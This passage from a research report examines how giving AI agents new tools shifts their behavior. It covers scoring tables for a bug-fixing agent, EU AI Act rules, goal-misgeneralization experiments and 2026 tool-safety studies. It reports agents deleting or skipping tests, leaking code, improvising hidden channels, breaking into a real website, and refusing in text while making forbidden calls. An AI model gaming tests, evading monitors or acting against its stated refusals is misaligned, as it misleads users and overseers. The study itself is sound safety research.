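5. Does a separate restraint apply? Sharkey and colleagues suggest making an agent ask a human for permission before it uses the internet, spends money or runs code. A block is stronger than a review after the fact, and both are usually stronger than a written instruction.

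Each answer gets 2 points if it favors a shift, 0 if it rules one out, and 1 if it is partial or unknown. Multiplying the scores makes sense because a shift needs all five conditions, so a single 0 should make the product 0. The table below applies this scoring to the bug-fixing agent, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any experiment.

| Use of the new options | Feature kept | Feature lost | Reach | Notice | Cheaper | Loss not valued | No restraint | Product |
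|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a published fix found by web search | The bug is fixed | The agent worked out the fix | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Delete or weaken a failing test | The tests pass | The bug is fixed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Look up a setting that skips tests and add it to the test folder | The tests pass | The bug is fixed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Paste private code into a search query | The bug is fixed | The code stays private | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
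| Correct a test that was itself wrong | The agent does what the user wants | The original tests pass | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cite a web page in the summary without reading it | The summary gets a high rating | The summary is accurate | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Follow a web page's advice to turn off a security check | The agent follows the instructions in front of it | The agent does what the user wants | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
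| Edit the customer's own tests on another computer | The tests pass | The bug is fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Several of these scores are based on the search of the training records. Every option in which the agent would leave a bug in place scores 2 under "loss not valued" because of the 60 rewarded runs. Revealing private code scores 1 because the agent never had a chance to reveal any. Copying a published fix scores 2 because other models have taken similar shortcuts. OpenAI lists finding answers on public websites, or in the version history of code, among the simple shortcuts that make up most reward hacking.

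Deleting a test and skipping it through a setting have the same product for different reasons. The agent will easily think of deleting a test, but a human reviewer looks at changes to test files. The setting is harder to find, and nobody reviews it. If the company extended the review to settings files, the product for skipping would fall from 16 to 8. The company could also let the agent add new files to the test folder but not change existing ones. That would stop it from deleting tests, but not from skipping them, because the setting can go in a new file.

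The products are rough, since changing one answer from unknown to yes doubles a product. A row with 16 is therefore not clearly more likely to cause a shift than a row with 8. The products also don't measure how much harm a shift would do. Copying a published fix has the highest product, but most customers would be happy with the result if the license allows it. It would be a serious problem if the company were using the tasks to measure how well the agent programs. Leaking private code has a lower product but could do more damage than anything else in the table. A company with time for only a few paired trials, which run the same task with and without the new option, might sensibly choose to test for leaks of private code and for one of the two ways around the tests. The company would welcome a shift toward correcting wrong tests, so it would lose something by blocking that shift.

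### Affordances in audits and in EU rules

Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances, such as its internet access, through risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. They argue that affordances are a more direct cause of risk than whether a system is in training or deployment, since an agent can have internet access in either. Four things determine a system's affordances: how widely people use it, the tools and software around it, whether it learns while interacting with the world, and its guardrails. Their *deployment audits* check that nobody deliberately grants a system too many affordances, and their *security audits* reduce the risk that it gains them unintentionally.

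Auditing a system's tendencies is harder than auditing its capabilities. One demonstration proves that a system can do something dangerous, but learning whether it tends to do so requires a representative sample of settings, and there are far too many settings to try them all. A table of likely separations can't make the sample representative, but it identifies settings where behavior could plausibly change.

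In the EU, affordances are already part of the rules for the most capable AI models. The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Providers can use a voluntary code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), to show that they meet these duties. The code groups the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group for affordances and other sources. The third group begins with access to tools, including other AI models. The ability to use tools is listed separately under capabilities, so a provider has to consider both what a model could do with a tool and whether it has one.

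A change of tools can trigger a new assessment under this code. Before a provider releases a model, it must report to the EU's AI Office why the systemic risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a material change in the model's affordances through "access to additional tools". A provider that makes such a change deliberately must complete a full reassessment before putting it on the market, though it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply. Providers also commit to lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, and may define these points by affordances.

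Many changes of tools would not meet that test. An agent that deletes tests at one software company is unlikely to pose a systemic risk, however often it does so. The chapter also applies to model providers, not to companies that build products on their models, although providers should consider the software into which others can be expected to integrate a model. If the bug-fixing company had built its agent on another company's model, the code would not require it to reassess anything when it added web search. The duty to finish the reassessment before release does not cover tools that a provider gives only to agents it uses internally, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one.

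Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that from 2 December 2027, some deployers of high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment and update the assessment if relevant elements change. A new tool could be such a change, but a bug-fixing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Uuk reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments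 after recent incidents.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion, and that evaluations have focused on standard releases and covered other forms of access less consistently. That analysis concerns biological risk, but the same discretion applies to a new tool, since the provider is the first to decide whether the change is material. The provider can hardly decide this well without asking which features the tool would separate, and the code does not specifically require it to ask. The broader rule that Sharkey and colleagues propose would close this gap, but it would require an audit for every plug-in. A reasonable compromise would be to fill in the table for every new option and commission an audit only if the table contains a likely or very harmful separation.

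### Where the list fails

The procedure misses features that nobody thought to name. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to work independently, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work through a channel they had improvised. OpenAI believes this behavior began as a generalization from training in which some agents could delegate work to others and communicate with them. In that training, agents in contact with each other were also working on a shared task. People preparing a hacking test would naturally list what the grader checks but could easily overlook a feature from a different part of training, especially if they had turned off communication for the test.

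Two people can list features independently and then compare lists. If one names 8 features, the other names 10, and 5 appear on both lists, they have 13 between them. A method that ecologists use to count animals estimates the total as 8 × 10 / 5 = 16, so about three are missing from both lists. The estimate assumes that the two people miss features independently. Colleagues tend to overlook the same things, so the true total is probably higher. It helps if one of the two did not work on the training.

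A list of features can also miss what tools make possible in combination. OpenAI (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked agents to break into a simulated network and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running a server inside the test environment that contained attack code meant for software in the simulation. It exposed the server by using a public service that gives a private computer an address on the internet. Internet access let the model use the service, and permission to run programs let it set up the server, but putting attack code on the public internet required both. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted it. The institute had named the systems that were off limits but had not told the agents how they could use the open internet, and it thinks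 this may have contributed to the incident.

Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so checking every combination is impractical. It is easier to start with a feature the company especially wants to keep, such as the privacy of its code, and work out how it could be lost. Code can leak only if the agent can both read it and send data out, so the company needs to check only the tools that let the agent do one or the other.

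The hardest options to list are those that exist because of an accident in the infrastructure. In another case that OpenAI describes, the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a fictional target. Based on the intended setup, the score for reaching a real website would have been 0. But a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet, and the target's name happened to match a real domain. One model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation.

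That case also exposes a flaw in the scoring. The model seems not to have noticed that it had a new option, so its score for noticing would also have been 0, but the harm still occurred. It was attacking its assigned target as instructed, and the connection changed what the attack accomplished. If an agent's usual behavior would separate two features by itself, the score for noticing should be 2.

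The channel in the Hugging Face incident also came from infrastructure. OpenAI had given agents an internal service for installing software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave files there for one another and, later, that they could send internet requests through it. An inventory entry that read "can install packages" would have missed both. For any service that several agents share, the entry should state what an agent can write to it, who can read that, and what else the service can connect to. Documentation may be wrong about all three, so an engineer should test them from inside the agent's environment before anyone enters a 0 for reach. The engineer also has to repeat the tests after every repair. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, the messages were erased, but agents soon found another way to leave them there.

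## How often game-playing agents shift

A table of likely separations shows where an agent's behavior could change, but not how often it does. Researchers have studied the frequency of these changes most closely in simple video games, where they know exactly what earned reward, can separate two features by moving one object, and can train hundreds of agents to compare.

At the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, Langosco and colleagues presented the first experiments designed to show the effect. They used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. Their agents received only the screen's pixels as input and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The training method uses two networks, an *actor* that picks the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow.

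### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, which tied reaching the coin to reaching the end. In the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

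An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it in some levels. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent collects when the coin is invisible. Agents that could see the coin missed it less often, so the coin had some influence on them. They chart these rates without stating the percentages, but a replication named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. If the baseline agent's successes were all accidents, most of the standard agent's would have been too, and it got only about 8% of the coins that an indifferent agent would have missed (3.63 / 44.5).

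Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a different training method and 10 random seeds. A *seed* is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial parameters. Over 1,000 episodes, their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

Langosco and colleagues ran two experiments in mazes, with a mouse as the agent. In the first, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training and in a random place during the test. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In the second, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which exclude mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line. With that many runs, the true rate for those agents could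 plausibly be between 81% and 94%. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the mouse to seek the color or the shape, which always appeared together in training.

In the last game, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Half of the keys were useless, and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

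Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall passable to test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall or moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was moving right. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 screen images, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to those estimates. The agent and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin. Someone using the critic to predict the agent's behavior at a passable wall would have expected it to stay there.

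### How many exceptions training needs

The CoinRun result depends on how rarely the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. When no levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents generally ignored a coin that had moved. When 2% of levels did, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The researchers counted separately how often an agent died or got stuck, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a different goal.

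Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. However, coins away from the end were common in training. The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it was slightly before the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

Small changes to the cheese's position in training helped the mouse less. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. As the region grew, the mouse found randomly placed cheese more often, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

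The 2% figure does not hold for every game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied the share of training levels that separated the features from 0.001% to 10% in three similar games, and evaluated each agent on 256 levels that separated them. With standard training, agents kept going to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to teach the mouse to go for the cheese.

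The same paper proves that a small share of separating levels may not prevent an agent from learning the proxy. If scores range from 0 to 1 and α is again the share of separating levels in training, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose points only in those levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. When α is no larger than ε, an agent that finishes training within ε of the best score could still be pursuing the proxy. With α at 1%, such an agent loses at most 0.01 points on average, which is easy to miss in a noisy training run. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. How often it happens depends on the game and the learning method, so a developer who finds exceptions in 2% of the training records can't assume they were enough to prevent it.

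### Three agents that kept a habit too long

Shah and colleagues also observed shifts in agents without moving a coin. One agent learned to follow its partner through a course of colored spheres. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through a training episode, so the agent also learned to remember the order. In the test, the partner stayed throughout, and the researchers ran the agent 100 times with each of three partners: an expert, a random partner and an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere next. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent had also been separately trained to predict where the partner was, which may have made it more likely to follow, although following never earned a reward in itself.

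In the monster game, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields nearly always helped. In the 200-step test episodes, agents had often destroyed every monster by about step 25, but those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The shift was partial, because they still collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent that always put shields first would have. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues trained 10 agents for each episode length, dropped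 the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each.

The tree game never resets, and the agent keeps learning as it plays. Each tree it chops is worth a point, and up to 10 trees grow on the grid. When n trees are left, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance of a tree growing back is 22% with five trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting faster always earned it more points. Once it was good enough, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. When the researchers set the minimum chance to zero, the trees never came back. They show one randomly chosen run and report the same pattern with other seeds. The agent's own progress, rather than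 any outside change, separated fast chopping from a good long-term harvest.

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they did not design the anti-expert case, which arose from earlier work on agents that learn from others. The other two cases took more effort. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the results had needed (*All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*). Rohin Shah replied, from memory, that the team had to adjust the monster game quite a bit before it gave clean results. At first the agents just ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster. The tree game began as a never-ending version of the monster game, which the agents failed to learn until the team simplified it. The team also tried many other ideas that never worked well enough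 to publish.

### The same training with a different seed

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior with several seeds, which might suggest that the training setup determines which goal an agent learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this for the choice between the gem and the line, with more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes.

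They first found a flaw in the original experiment. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the red line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The agent may have taken the gem in some runs because it couldn't see the line, but that doesn't explain the whole result. Even if the agent took the gem every time the line was invisible, it must also have taken the gem in about 78% of the other runs to reach 89% overall.

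Their own version used small mazes without dead ends and objects in pure colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and test each on 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most agents still moved through the maze competently.

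The likely cause is how screens represent color. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, which the agent receives as separate channels, and it can learn to spot a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red channel has little reason to approach a green line, so it takes the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both the line and the gem, and may choose by shape. Chance determines which channel an agent comes to rely on. With plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line, so their apparent preference for color over shape was partly a preference for one channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not fully explain the agents' choices. They expected no such split among agents trained on a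 pure red line, which is visible in only one channel, but those agents also split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem.

Some habits were much rarer. Out of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained 10 agents would miss a habit that rare about 98% of the time. Even if all 10 agents behaved alike, as many as a quarter of all seeds could still produce agents that behave differently. Test results therefore apply to the particular agent tested, and an agent retrained with the same data and code needs its own test.

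### What earlier training leaves behind

The largest recent study of this kind, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), varied the training history instead of the seed. It trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. This gave 108 agents, and adding a decoy object to some of the training mazes brought the total to 298. The study then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had trained to reach, with 100 episodes for each pair.

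The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Leaving out near-ties, a ranking of objects based on three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favor in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time, even though reward had never depended on such a ranking. Shape generally mattered more than color, the reverse of the original gem result. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, though one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects.

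Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target, and the values of the features that stand out most to the network rise fastest. This matches the earlier model of the support assistant, where training determined only the sum wA + wB, but it also explains how the sum is divided. The values below are calculated from their fitted numbers, with every feature's value starting at zero for simplicity.

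| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The agent in the last row most recently trained on a diamond, but it values crosses twice as much as diamonds. Given a blue cross and a blue diamond, it would take the cross in about 60% of the runs in which it reached either. Red already had some value when the second stage began, so the diamond needed to gain less. Brown and Young saw both effects in the real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, and when the two goals shared a feature, the second goal's other feature gained less value.

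With 57 fitted parameters, the model identified the favored object in 88% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right in 77%. These scores come from the data used to fit the model, but a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance. That is encouraging for predicting shifts from training records. It is less clear that the model captures the effect of training history itself, because Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone can reverse a preference. Brown and Young reply that their many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as extra seeds.

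### Few of these tests add an option

These studies are the usual evidence that trained agents shift, but in most of them the researchers changed the agent's surroundings and not its options. The table sorts the studies by what was changed.

| Case | Change at test | Result | New option in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved (Langosco and colleagues) | Rearranged objects | Agents usually ran past the coin | No |
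| CoinRun, passable wall (Langosco and colleagues) | Added an option | Agent passed through in 114 of 114 cases | Yes |
| Maze, cheese moved (Langosco and colleagues) | Rearranged objects | Mouse went to the corner | No |
| Maze, gem or line (Langosco and colleagues) | Replaced an object | Mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs | No |
| Keys and chests (Langosco and colleagues) | Changed the numbers of objects | Agent collected useless keys | No |
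| Sphere course (Shah and colleagues) | Replaced the partner | Agent followed the anti-expert and did worse than a random policy | No |
| Monster game (Shah and colleagues) | Lengthened the episode, so that the danger ended | Agents took more shields and fewer apples | Borderline |
| Tree game (Shah and colleagues) | None; the agent's skill grew | Agent cut down all the trees, then recovered | No |
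| Gem or line, many seeds (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | Replaced objects | Preferences varied with the seed | No |
| Corner, dish and keys (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*) | Rearranged objects or changed their numbers | Agents pursued the proxy unless about 1% to 10% of training levels separated the features | No |
| Colored shapes (Brown and Young) | Replaced objects | Preferences followed shape more than color, and earlier goals persisted | No |

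Only the passable wall clearly adds an option, because pressing "right" at the end of the level now does something it never did before. But it separated two proxies, moving right and being at the wall, neither of which was the designers' intended goal. The monster game is borderline because extra time can count as an option, and the agents used it to get rid of the danger. A looser definition would also count the yellow gem, because the mouse could pick it up and had never seen one before. Under the strict definition, none of these experiments tests the support assistant's situation, in which a new tool lets an agent achieve a proxy without the intended result.

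The results are still relevant because the shifts have the same cause. However, the games don't test whether agents discover a new tool and learn to use it. For example, a mouse needs no new skill to walk to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

### From a rate in a game to a rate in use

All of these rates apply only when the features are separated, which the experimenters arranged in most or all of the test levels. An agent might ignore the coin in 90% of levels where it has moved. If the coin has moved in one of every 1,000 levels of the released game, players will see the failure in about 9 levels out of 10,000. If a later update moves the coin in every level, they will see it in 9 out of 10.

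The rates are harder to generalize because Shah's team reworked or discarded many attempts that didn't show a clear shift. Some of those attempts failed because the agents never learned the game, so they don't show that a competent agent would have kept the intended goal. Brown and Young's study is less affected by this kind of selection because they tested every pair of objects in their set, including pairs for which they had no particular expectation. But they also chose a setting in which color and shape were perfectly correlated.

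The game-playing agents also differ from those that companies now deploy, because most of them started from random parameters and learned one small game. A language model's earlier training might help it keep the intended feature, but it also makes the model better at finding other ways to earn a reward. The game results therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how often agents that use software tools will shift.

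To estimate reliably how often agents shift, researchers would need to sample tied features without knowing which ones would cause trouble, and to record the tests in which the agent didn't fail. In 2022, the DeepMind team opened a public spreadsheet for examples of goal misgeneralization. People submit only failures to it, so researchers can use it to study how varied the failures are but not to calculate how often they occur.

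## How safety behavior changes when language models get tools

When a language model can only write text, saying the safe thing and doing the safe thing are tied features. If a customer asks a bank's text-only chatbot to send $2,000 despite a $1,000 limit and the chatbot declines, no money moves, and a grader can check everything that happened by reading the reply. A tool for transferring money separates the two features, because the model can now decline in words and send the money anyway, or send it without mentioning the limit.

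Most of the game experiments rearranged objects, which does not strictly add an option. Researchers who study language models can add one by running the same request with and without a tool, and several groups did so in 2026. Their results are easier to compare if we separate *attempted violations*, the forbidden actions an agent tried, from *completed violations*, the ones that took effect. A model without tools can commit neither, which complicates the comparisons.

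### A bank with a $1,000 limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank that allowed at most $1,000 per transfer. Its rules also banned *structuring*, which means splitting a payment to get around the limit. The model had one tool for making transfers and another for writing to a log.

Each request came in three versions. In the text-only version, the model received the same instructions and rules but no tools. In the other two, it had both tools. The bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through in one of these versions, and blocked them in the other. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received 50 requests of each of five kinds in all three versions, for a total of 50 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,500 runs.

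Some requests simply asked for the transfer. Others called it an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic first, claimed administrative authority, or described an emergency. All were ordinary business requests rather than attacks. The table shows how often each model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer when it had tools, with 95% margins of error.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
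|---|---|---|
| Plain (baseline) | 63% ± 8.8 | 0% |
| Internal adjustment (ambiguity) | 85% ± 6.4 | 76% ± 8.1 |
| Arithmetic (complexity) | 82% ± 6.9 | 57% ± 9.2 |
| Administrative authority (authority) | 44% ± 9.3 | 26% ± 8.0 |
| Emergency (utility) | 12% ± 4.2 | 18% ± 6.5 |

Without tools, Llama 3.1 never wrote anything that broke the rules. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model without tools declined to send $2,000 because of the limit. With tools, it sent $1,000 twice in response to the same request, which is the structuring that the rules banned.

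The paper concludes that access to tools causes the violations. But part of the contrast is built into the experiment, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. A fairer text-only version would ask the model to write the payment order it wants the bank to carry out. If it wrote "$2,000" there too, the tool would only have revealed an existing tendency. The experiment does show that a model can state a limit correctly in one setting and break it in another, so its text answers aren't a reliable guide to how it will act with tools.

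The abstract also reports that both models complied perfectly in text, but the results contradict this for Mistral. Its text responses broke the rules in 2% of authority requests, 18% of arithmetic requests and 18% of emergency requests. Its violation rate for emergency requests was also 18% with tools, so there is no sign that the tool made a difference there.

The finding Yu and colleagues emphasize most is a gap between attempted and completed violations. They report that when requests included arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, and they infer that the bank's controls stopped about half of the attempted violations. A simpler explanation is that they divided the completions by too many runs. They say the completion rate comes from the tool version that let transfers through, but that version had only 50 runs of each kind, and 41% of 50 is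 20.5, which can't be a count of runs. The figure makes sense only as 41 out of 100, with both tool versions pooled. The bank blocked forbidden transfers in half of those runs, so the 41 completions must have come from the other 50. That is a rate of 82%, the same as the attempt rate. On this reading, every attempt succeeded unless the bank blocked it, and the 41% reflects the researchers' decision to block transfers in half of the runs.

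Llama 3.1 broke the limit in 63% of plain requests but only 12% of emergencies, which is puzzling because an emergency should make violations more likely. Perhaps the dramatic wording made the model more cautious. Some violations in the arithmetic requests may be miscalculations rather than shifts in behavior. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would break such a limit.

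### The same request in chat and with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests that a model could help with even when it had no tools. The requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version for chat and two for a model with tools, one of which added pressure to comply. In chat, a model could help by writing an answer, while a model with tools could make a call that broke a rule, such as starting a wire transfer without an approval ticket. A program checked each call against 20 such rules, and another language model judged whether the chat replies were refusals.

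Five open-weight models each received 384 harmful requests in all three versions. With tools, each model made an unsafe call on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, even without the added pressure. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the same rate for requests the model had not refused.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
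|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat is therefore some evidence that a model will act safely, but how strong depends on the model. Refusal is associated with a risk of unsafe action that is lower by half for Llama 3.1 but by only a sixth for Qwen3. A comparison based on chat refusals would slightly favor Qwen3 over Command R, even though Qwen3 made about five times as many unsafe calls.

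Gupta and colleagues' main measure counts only cases where a model refused in chat but made an unsafe call when it had tools. Across all harmful requests, two of the five models made unsafe calls more often than they failed to refuse in chat (54% against 25% for Qwen3, and 29% against 24% for Llama 3.1). The other three made unsafe calls less often than they gave unsafe replies in chat (17% against 37% for Gemma, 35% against 57% for Mistral, and 11% against 33% for Command R). This doesn't prove that tools made them safer, because a model that makes no call can still write something harmful, and the program checked only the calls. Command R also used tools less than the others did, making calls on only 11% of harmful requests, all of them unsafe.

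The requests for models with tools named specific tools to use, while the chat versions mentioned none, so Gupta and colleagues say they can't attribute the difference to the tools alone. Explicit safety reminders reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

A text-only comparison can also make a lack of tools look like safe behavior. Asked to email someone a threat, a model with no email tool might decline only because it can't send email. If a test counts that as safe behavior, some "refusals" will disappear when the model gets tools, even though it never objected to the request. Many requests in *AgentHarm*, a widely used set of harmful tasks for agents, need tools, so *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals on those tasks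 that cite harm from refusals that cite only missing tools.

Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activations can control whether it refuses in chat. Gupta and colleagues estimated this direction by comparing activations on harmful and benign requests, then measured how strongly each request activated it. In four of the five models, requests activated it less when the model had tools. In comparisons between a run with an unsafe call and a run without one, the unsafe run had the lower activation 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

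Resetting the activation to its value in chat prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no call. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were still unsafe. The signal that produces refusals in chat thus seems to affect whether a model acts, but hardly affects how carefully it acts.

### Refusing and calling in the same run

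A model can also refuse a request and still make the forbidden tool call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, searched for such cases in 17,420 runs with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In every run, the model had tools and worked as an assistant in one of six fields, such as law or pharmaceuticals. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreak techniques, so the paper's rates describe models under attack more than models doing routine work.

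With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful scenarios, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude led mainly because it made no tool calls at all in 74% of these runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Telling the models to check that an action was authorized raised the overall rate from 80% to 95% for Claude and from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2.

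Even with those safety instructions, the models made a forbidden call and then refused in their final text in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with instructions to use its tools proactively, where it had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%). For Claude, the share was 7%.

Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The test scores only the text that follows the last call, so they can include a model that looked up patient records and then refused to share them because of what they contained. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the query itself is the violation because it reaches the database whatever the model writes afterwards. They are right in the case of a hospital that must account for every access to a patient's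 file, but for a company worried only about what users see, a lookup followed by a refusal is much better than a leak.

Their experiment also compares attempts and completions more soundly than the simulated bank does. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. But the software reduced the share of runs in which personal data reached the final text by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

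In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was a jailbreak and that it would not bypass any security measures. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could determine whether the user had permission, and it tried to read four passwords and keys. Software blocked these calls, but they would have succeeded in the runs without it. When an agent relies on its tools to check whether a user has permission, its safety depends on the permissions set on those tools.

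### What influences the decision to call

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied the decision to use a tool separately from what happens afterward. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a single tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page. For comparison, the models also received requests to summarize the same pages.

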